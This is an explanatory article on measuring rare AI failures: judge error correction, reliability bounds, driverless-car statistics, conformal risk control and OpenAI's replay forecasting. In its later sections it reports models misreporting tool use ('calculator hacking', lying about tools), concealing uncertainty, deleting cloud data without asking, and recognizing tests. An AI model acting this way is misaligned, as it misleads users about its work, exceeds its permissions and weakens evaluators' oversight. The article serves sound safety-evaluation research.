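| Failure rate, 150 answers per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |

Collecting thirty times as many answers barely changed the failure rates, but it doubled the number of prompts known to cause failures for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. Of the 4,923 prompts that caused no failure in Qwen's first five answers, 16% caused one in the longer run.

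To find such prompts with less computation, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-answer results to predict how likely a prompt was to cause a failure, based on its wording and meaning. They then ranked the prompts that had looked clean, scoring each with a classifier that had not been trained on any prompt with the same intent. Among the top tenth for Qwen, 41% failed in the longer run, and these made up a quarter of all the hidden failures. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 19% of the hidden failures.

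For Qwen, the much simpler method of ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed worked almost as well as the classifier. It found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier. Prompts that cause failures often seem to resemble each other, at least within one test suite.

A tester can't use the failures found this way to estimate the failure rate directly, because the chosen prompts are riskier than average. A low score also doesn't prove that a prompt is safe, since three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures came from prompts scoring outside the top tenth.

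### What the judge's mistakes do to the count

Because judges flag some harmless answers, a judge's false-positive rate, f (one minus its specificity), sets a floor under the rates that a tester can measure directly. Solving the earlier formula for the true failure rate gives a corrected estimate:

r = (judged rate − f) / (sensitivity − f)

Suppose a judge flags 1.5% of answers, catches 95% of real failures and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The corrected failure rate is 0.005/0.94, or about 0.53%. But if the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3%, the corrected rate could range from 0.85% down to 0.21%. Narrowing this range requires a better estimate of the judge's errors, not more answers from the model.

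Those errors also depend on which answers people check. In the AIRBench study, one of the researchers labeled 200 answers without seeing the labels from the judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The researcher considered 96 of the answers failures, and the judge had flagged 73 of those, a sensitivity of 76%. The judge had also flagged 17 of the 104 answers that the researcher considered harmless, a false-positive rate of 16%.

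That 16% can't apply to the whole experiment, because the judge flagged only 0.63% of all Gemma's answers. The 200 answers must have contained a far higher share of flagged cases than the full set. To correct a failure rate, a tester needs error rates from a random sample of the same kind of answers.

The missed failures could matter more than the false alarms. In the checked sample, the researcher found failures in 21% of the answers that the judge had passed. If only 1% of all the Gemma answers that the judge passed were failures, Gemma's true failure rate would be about 1.5%, more than twice the measured rate.

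For very rare failures, people can check every flagged answer. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags about 3,000 harmless answers in three million, which is few enough to read. Checking them removes the floor that false positives set on the measured rate, but the judge still misses some failures. If people confirm none of the flagged answers as failures, the upper bound is 3/(n × sensitivity). With a sensitivity of 76%, a bound of one in a million requires 3.9 million answers instead of three million.

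### What a clean record predicts

We cannot work out how likely the next million uses are to go well from an upper bound on the failure rate alone. Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics to address it, starting with a belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results.

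Suppose that before the test every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. The chance of n clean trials is then the average of (1 − r)^n over all these rates, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials are clean after n clean ones:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

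Littlewood and Strigini derived that after t0 hours of operation without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t0/(t0 + t). This chance is one half when t equals t0, and about one in 1,000 when t is 1,000 times longer. About the same result holds for counts of tests, with n tests passed in place of t0 and m future tests in place of t.

By the rule of three, if a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A rate at that bound would produce three failures on average in the next n trials, so a model with no failures in the first test could still fail a few times in a second period of the same length.

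Testing takes impossibly long for systems that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. By their formula, a system must run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before it can be given even a 50% chance of running another billion without failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one unit running, and 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

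Language models are much easier to test in this respect because an answer takes seconds and a developer can run thousands of copies at once, although copies of one model share its flaws. But the number of uses can grow just as easily. If a model handles three million test prompts without a failure and then three billion prompts in use, the uniform prior gives about a one in 1,000 chance that none of those three billion uses fails.

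A uniform prior is pessimistic because it starts from an expected failure rate of 50%. Someone with good reason to expect a low rate can draw a stronger conclusion from the same test, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that is required to have an even chance of lasting a million hours and has run for 1,000 hours of testing without failure. To conclude that it meets this requirement, an observer would have to believe before the test that it had a roughly 46% chance of lasting a million hours. They argue that such a belief needs scientific support, and that a good development process usually provides too little.

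Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less. In test data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out. The same problem arises when a developer retrains a language model after a test and wants to rely on the old results.

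### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a practical example of this arithmetic, because their mileage and the risk from human drivers are both fairly well known. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, calculates how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It uses US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

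| Goal, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three: 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to show, before release, that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

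By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using exact intervals like those above. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, or 841 fewer, which implies that its cars had about 183 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,024. With that many crashes, chance is a minor source of error. The comparison itself is more uncertain, partly because it is hard to know how many human crashes are never reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded US research institute IIHS, describes a separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles that found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

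The evidence on serious injuries comes from fewer crashes but is still strong. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes against an expected 58. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99% if the expected number is right. Detecting such a large difference takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20% improvement in the RAND table.

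Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and it gives no separate figure for them. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths over the same distance. The US rate has since risen, to about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would cause 3.6 deaths. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers at these rates, they would have a 3% to 5% chance of causing no deaths and a 12% to 21% chance of causing at most one. A single death could therefore decide whether the result is statistically significant.

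Even these expected numbers are rough. They include freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison, and crash rates vary so much from place to place that the company advises against using national averages.

It can also be unclear which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. The crash happened after the period Waymo's statistics cover, but those statistics include crashes regardless of fault, while a study of deaths caused by driving software might leave this one out. The criterion matters most when the count is close to zero, as with a language model's judge.

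The 11 billion miles in the RAND table would not be necessary if driverless cars prevented most deaths. Suppose their death rate were 80% below the 2013 average. They would then have an 87% chance of causing two deaths or fewer in about 580 million miles, slightly more than twice Waymo's total. A count that low over that distance would be enough to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the 2013 average.

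Until then, the case that Waymo's cars prevent deaths rests mainly on their injury record. Cars with far fewer serious crashes probably also have fewer fatal ones, but a system could in principle prevent many injuries and still cause more deaths. Waymo says this is why it counts serious injuries and deaths together. Its figures also combine all software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the newest one. Waymo accumulated these miles largely by carrying passengers on public roads, so most of the evidence came only after release.

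## Guarantees built from calibration data

Developers can use test results to adjust a model's safeguards as well as to measure its failure rate. Suppose a classifier gives every answer a suspicion score, and a filter withholds answers that score above a cutoff. A stricter filter stops more failures but also withholds more harmless answers, so the developer wants the loosest cutoff that keeps the failure rate below a target. A cutoff that only just meets the target on the test cases may have done so by luck. *Conformal* methods add a margin for luck and give a guarantee about the next case that holds for any distribution of prompts and scores. They need a *calibration sample*, a set of cases with known outcomes that the developer did not use to build the classifier.

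### Exchangeability

The guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the next case are *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the same cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one prompt distribution are exchangeable. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that exchangeable cases need not be independent. Suppose someone picks one of two differently biased coins at random and flips it many times. Early heads make later heads more likely, because they are evidence that the coin is the one that lands heads more often, yet every order of the same results is equally probable.

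Exchangeability fails if users' requests change after calibration. It also fails if the sample contains many answers to the same prompt, since these tend to resemble each other. In one comparison in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), the 95% upper bound on the error rate was 1.4% when 1,724 answers were counted separately, and 2.1% when the 418 problems they answered were counted instead.

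### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single guess with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a model scores how badly each possible diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. The developer looks up the score of the correct diagnosis for each of 99 past patients and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. For the next patient, the set includes every diagnosis that scores at or below the cutoff.

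If the 100 patients are exchangeable, the score of the next patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores (ignoring ties). The set contains that diagnosis if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a 90% probability. In general, for n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets may then be too large to be useful.

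A long text has too many possible versions to list. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes earlier methods that instead split an answer into separate claims and use a score to filter out unreliable ones. Some of these methods then use a language model to repair the remaining text, which can introduce new false claims.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from errors to any loss with a known maximum, B. For a filter, the loss could be 1 if a harmful answer gets through and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the failure rate. If R is the average loss on the calibration sample at a given setting, the developer chooses the loosest setting for which

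(n/(n + 1)) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the largest possible loss on the next case. With 999 calibration cases, B = 1 and a target of 1%, the condition becomes (failures + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01. The developer can loosen the filter until it lets through up to nine failures, and the expected loss on the next case is then at most 1%.

The proof compares the chosen setting with an ideal one, which the developer could find only by knowing the next case's loss in advance. The ideal setting is the loosest at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The real formula uses the largest possible loss for the next case, so it never gives a looser setting than the ideal one. The cases are exchangeable, so the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and its expected loss at the ideal setting is at most α. Its expected loss at the chosen setting is no higher, because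 a stricter setting never increases the loss.

That last step requires that making the filter stricter never increases the loss on any case. This is true of a cutoff on a fixed score, but many other settings, such as the wording of a model's instructions, can't all be ordered from loose to strict. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, however low the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which roughly means that adding one case has little effect on the chosen setting.

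### One in a million takes a million cases

Even if no calibration case fails, the formula still requires B/(n + 1) ≤ α, or

n ≥ B/α − 1

With B = 1 and a target of one in a million, the developer needs at least 999,999 calibration cases. If one case fails at the chosen setting, the minimum rises to 1,999,999. When a smaller sample can't meet the target, the method uses the strictest setting, which for a filter may mean withholding every answer.

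The minimum number of calibration cases depends as much on the largest possible loss as on the target loss. If a single failure could cost $1 billion and the developer wants an expected loss of at most $1 per use, that minimum is about a billion cases.

Conformal prediction has the same limit. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) points out that the method gives an infinitely wide interval when α is below 1/(n + 1). A flood forecast with an infinitely wide interval would contain the true water level but be useless for planning.

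Some targets are also out of reach because the model is wrong too often. A system can lower the error rate among its answers by declining some questions, and it declines the fewest if it declines only those it would get wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that a model with an error rate μ above the target α must therefore decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its questions. On one set of factual questions, five open models were wrong 80% of the time on average. To reach a 10% error rate, they would have to decline at least 78% of the questions, and more if they also declined some they would have answered correctly. Of the 716 combinations of models, tasks, confidence scores and targets of 20% or less that Kotte tried, only 51 to 80 received a guarantee, depending on the statistical bound.

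### An average over samples and cases

Conformal risk control needs at least 999,999 clean cases, about a third of the three million that the rule of three requires for the same target. It needs fewer because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected loss averaged over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn, so the failure rate can be above the target for the sample actually drawn.

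Pasche and colleagues give the formula for how much the error rate of conformal prediction varies between calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% target, the error rate has a standard deviation of three percentage points and exceeds 15% for about 6% of samples. With 999,999 cases and a target of one in a million, the error rate exceeds the target for 37% of samples and is more than three times the target for 5%.

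Angelopoulos and colleagues saw similar variation when they used their method to limit the share of polyp tissue that a model missed in medical images. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, just under the 10% target. But the standard deviation was 1.14 points, so the model missed more than 10% in many of the splits.

A developer who has only one calibration sample may want a guarantee that holds for 95% of calibration samples. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate must then be below the target, which again requires three million clean cases.

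The guarantee also applies only to the average across cases. If 2% of harmful requests are in one language, a filter could let through half of those and none of the others, and still let through only 1% overall. The same can happen with a particular user, topic or prompt. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that no method can guarantee its error rate for every individual input without further assumptions, unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. Such a guarantee is difficult because the sample rarely contains another case just like the next one.

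Developers can still calibrate separately for groups they define in advance, but each group needs its own sample. A guarantee of one in a million for each of 50 languages would take about 50 million cases.

### Bounds on the worst cases

The average loss can be low even when a few answers are very harmful. Two measures from finance describe the high end of the distribution of losses. The *value at risk* at 90% is the loss that 90% of cases do not exceed. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 90% is the average loss of the worst 10%. Suppose 90 of 100 answers have a toxicity score of 0, and the other ten score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The average is 0.055 and the value at risk at 90% is 0, but the CVaR is 0.55.

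*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds both measures without assuming a shape for the distribution. The method sorts the losses in the sample and, for each one, calculates a lower bound on the share of all cases whose loss is no larger. These bounds all hold simultaneously with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The method then assumes the worst distribution of losses that the bounds allow, in which any cases that might lie beyond the largest loss in the sample have the maximum possible loss.

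The simplest such bound allows the same error across the whole distribution, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of cases and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this error is 1.4 percentage points. The bound therefore treats the worst 1.4% of cases as if they all had the maximum loss, so it gives no useful limit on losses in the worst 1%. Other versions allow less error at the ends of the distribution. In an object recognition test by Snell and colleagues, the simplest version guaranteed only that the CVaR was at most 1, its maximum. The best version guaranteed that it was at most 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207.

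Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, applied this approach to toxic language from Llama 2 7B. They generated 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and filtered them with an easily obtained toxicity score. They chose the cutoff for that score to keep the CVaR (the average of the worst cases) of a more reliable score below a target. On new prompts, the averages for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases stayed within the targets, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35.

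Their preferred version rejected fewer answers than methods like those of Snell and colleagues, but its guarantee becomes exact only as the sample size approaches infinity. The more reliable score also came from a classifier used in place of human raters, so the experiment does not show that people would have found the remaining answers acceptable.

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends the conformal risk control formula to CVaR, which requires much more data to control than the ordinary average. If B = 1 and no calibration case has any loss, a developer needs 19 cases to keep the ordinary average at or below 0.05, and 1,999 to keep the average of the worst 1% within the same limit.

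### Choosing a system prompt

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Because system prompts have no natural order from loose to strict, a developer has to test each candidate separately. Testing many candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of error by the number of candidates. To show with 90% confidence that a single prompt fails at most 10% of the time, a developer needs 22 trials without a failure, and with 20 candidates the requirement rises to 51 such trials for each.

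In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) compared 20 system prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 test cases. They required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a prompt's answers would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the most helpful answers missed the 92.5% target on new cases, but the most helpful of the prompts that had passed met it. The requirement does not restrict how toxic the other 7.5% of answers may be.

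Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, used similar bounds to choose prompts for a model that screens inputs for prompt injection (malicious instructions aimed at another model). They limited the share of attacks the screening model could miss to 10%, 20% or 30%. They first tested a fixed pool of 20 prompts in each of 12 settings, and in four settings, none passed.

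A second method rewrote prompts in response to earlier results and found a passing prompt in each of the 12 settings. Rewriting this way can fit prompts to chance features of the calibration sample, so the method restricts how much information the search gets from that sample. Every passing prompt from either method stayed within its limit on new test data. In one setting, the second method's prompt for the 10% limit missed 1% of attacks and let 78% of harmless inputs through. The prompt for the 30% limit missed 18% and let 89% through.

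These experiments support the theory for limits of 10% to 30% on attacks like those in the calibration sample.

### Losses larger than any in the sample

A developer can use a calibration sample to bound how often future losses will exceed the largest one in the sample, but not how large those losses will be. By the rule of three, after 10,000 cases the developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of future cases will have a larger loss than any so far. Any statement about the size of those larger losses has to come from the assumed maximum, B.

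For a toxicity score with a maximum of 1, this matters little, because even if that 0.03% of cases all had a loss of 1, they would add at most 0.03 to the average of the worst 1%. But harm measured in money or lives has no obvious maximum. With a maximum loss of B = 1,000, the same cases could add 30, and with no maximum the bound on the CVaR is infinite. The value at risk still has a finite bound up to the 99.97% level, because it does not depend on the size of losses beyond that level.

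To get a finite interval at higher confidence levels, Pasche and colleagues fit a curve to the largest calibration scores and extend it beyond them. The result is no longer free of assumptions because it depends on the tail continuing in the same pattern, which a rare failure of a different kind may not follow. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a similar problem in predicting where a physical system can end up. A conformal set can cover most of the sampled endpoints and still miss a separate region that the system rarely reaches.

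## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

Confidence bounds and conformal guarantees hold only if the test prompts resemble the ones people will send. Prompts written for a safety test rarely do, because they target particular dangers. OpenAI has therefore begun testing new models on conversations that people have had with older ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, and the paper by Williams and colleagues gives the details.

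### How a replay works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and GPT-5.4 is nearly ready. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, it gives GPT-5.4 the conversation up to and including that message, and GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI does not yet track, and any important ones become new categories. OpenAI then freezes the judges' instructions, measures how often each kind of failure occurs, and uses those rates as its forecasts. After the release, it applies the same judges to real GPT-5.4 conversations and compares the resulting rates with its forecasts.

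The replay regenerates only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies still come from GPT-5.2, and the user might have responded differently to GPT-5.4. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, conversations with file attachments and requests from software that calls the models directly, so the forecasts do not cover those uses.

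For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 served as the judge, and for these nine it could also read the model's reasoning. Measuring them therefore depends on the reasoning showing what the model is doing. If a future model's reasoning stopped showing this, the judge could miss failures, and the forecast and the realized rate could both fall and still agree.

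The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but OpenAI finished them only after the model's release. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The team first looked at the actual rates the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Will a failure become more or less common?

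OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These covered nine of the content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the actual failure rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

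Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism. Neither the old nor the new model failed on those prompts in any of the three releases, so they predicted no direction of change. Without these ties, the replays were right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times out of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

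### How close the predicted rates came

OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of 1.5x across the three releases. If the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by 1.5x would be 15 or about 6.7. The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Forecast | Realized rate | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
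| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven. For a safety decision, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous.

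Over all 60 pairs of forecasts and realized rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Forecasts can correlate this highly without predicting any change between models, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5x for both.

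Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this simple assumption. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the later count of failures:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of failures among N real replies. A lower score is better. The replays scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues tested the difference in scores by reversing its sign in every possible combination of categories. In 66% of the combinations, the average difference favored the replays at least as much as the observed average did (a p-value of 0.66), so the test gave no evidence that the replays were better overall.

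A few common failures dominate this score. The replays predicted lying about tools much better and fabricated facts much worse, and these differences nearly canceled out. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have almost tied. An earlier version of the analysis gave p = 0.20. The team later found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple assumption look worse than it was.

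OpenAI gives more weight to the categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5x, because those matter most when deciding whether to release a model. In those categories, the replays came closer to the realized rate than assuming no change did in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 in the other categories. But this split favors the replays, because assuming no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5x in every category that changed that much. Nobody knows before the release which categories those will be.

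The replays also predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap. The forecast rate corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replayed conversations, and the 95% interval for a count of three extends only to 8.8 cases, or 4.4 per 100,000.

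To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors, where every rate is for replies written by GPT-5.4:

forecast / realized rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / realized rate)

The first factor measures the effect of using older prompts. The second measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one, since the model and the source of the prompts are the same. One factor can be too high while the other is too low, so a forecast can be accurate partly by luck.

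Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5x. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replays with different software from what serves real users. They have since fixed this.

This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But the effect of using older prompts was small for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and a new model with new abilities could attract quite different requests.

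Using more recent conversations might also make the forecasts more accurate. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompts may explain some of the weekly variation. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on January 31, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began.

### Replaying work with tools

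Conversations with agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) are much harder to replay than conversations with chatbots. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and online services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the results of the commands. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using GPT-5.5 to replay work that GPT-5.4 had done. The simulator could consult the record of the original session and a database of earlier commands and their results. It also had read-only access to online services, and it could actually run some commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session.

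To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

That result does not show that the agent fails as often in the simulation as in reality. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself tested this more directly. The failure rates roughly matched the real ones, with differences just about within the margin of error.

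### Whether models notice the replay

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and replayed conversations seem to give them few clues that they are being tested. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify conversations as real use or tests, it labeled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For standard tests, the share was at least 98.9%, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

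Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of actual alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but they have been difficult to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) predicted that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment rules. It called the method experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what had happened.

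OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that series. But replays showed no significant difference in harassment between this model and GPT-5.5, so most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 probably comes from changes in the measurement. OpenAI would have to keep the old procedure running long enough to check how good its forecasts are.

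The July card reports a test of the simulated environment in which GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations. The median error was 1.2x for disallowed content and 1.5x for misaligned behavior such as dishonesty. These figures exclude the error from older prompts, so they are not comparable with the 1.5x for the earlier forecasts.

Some evidence also comes from real use. In replayed coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of the model.

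OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on replays of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. The card's account of this simulation does not compare any earlier forecast with actual rates.

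Astra also seemed to recognize the replays as tests more often than Sol did. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison with the original sessions is not exact because several models produced them. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this only removes cases where a model wrote its suspicion down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, so the problem may be growing.

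### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to the publication of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predicted failure rates were off by an average of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

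*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the realized rate. The predictions are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but too rough to show whether a model meets a strict limit.

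Replaying old conversations could still reveal new problems. GPT-5.1 was the first model with calculator hacking, and it showed the behavior about as often in WildChat replays as in real use. But forecast errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use than in the other categories. WildChat contains little tool use, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

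Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from 3.6x to 4.0x. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a judge can hardly tell that a response conceals doubts without seeing the reasoning behind it.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehavior. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

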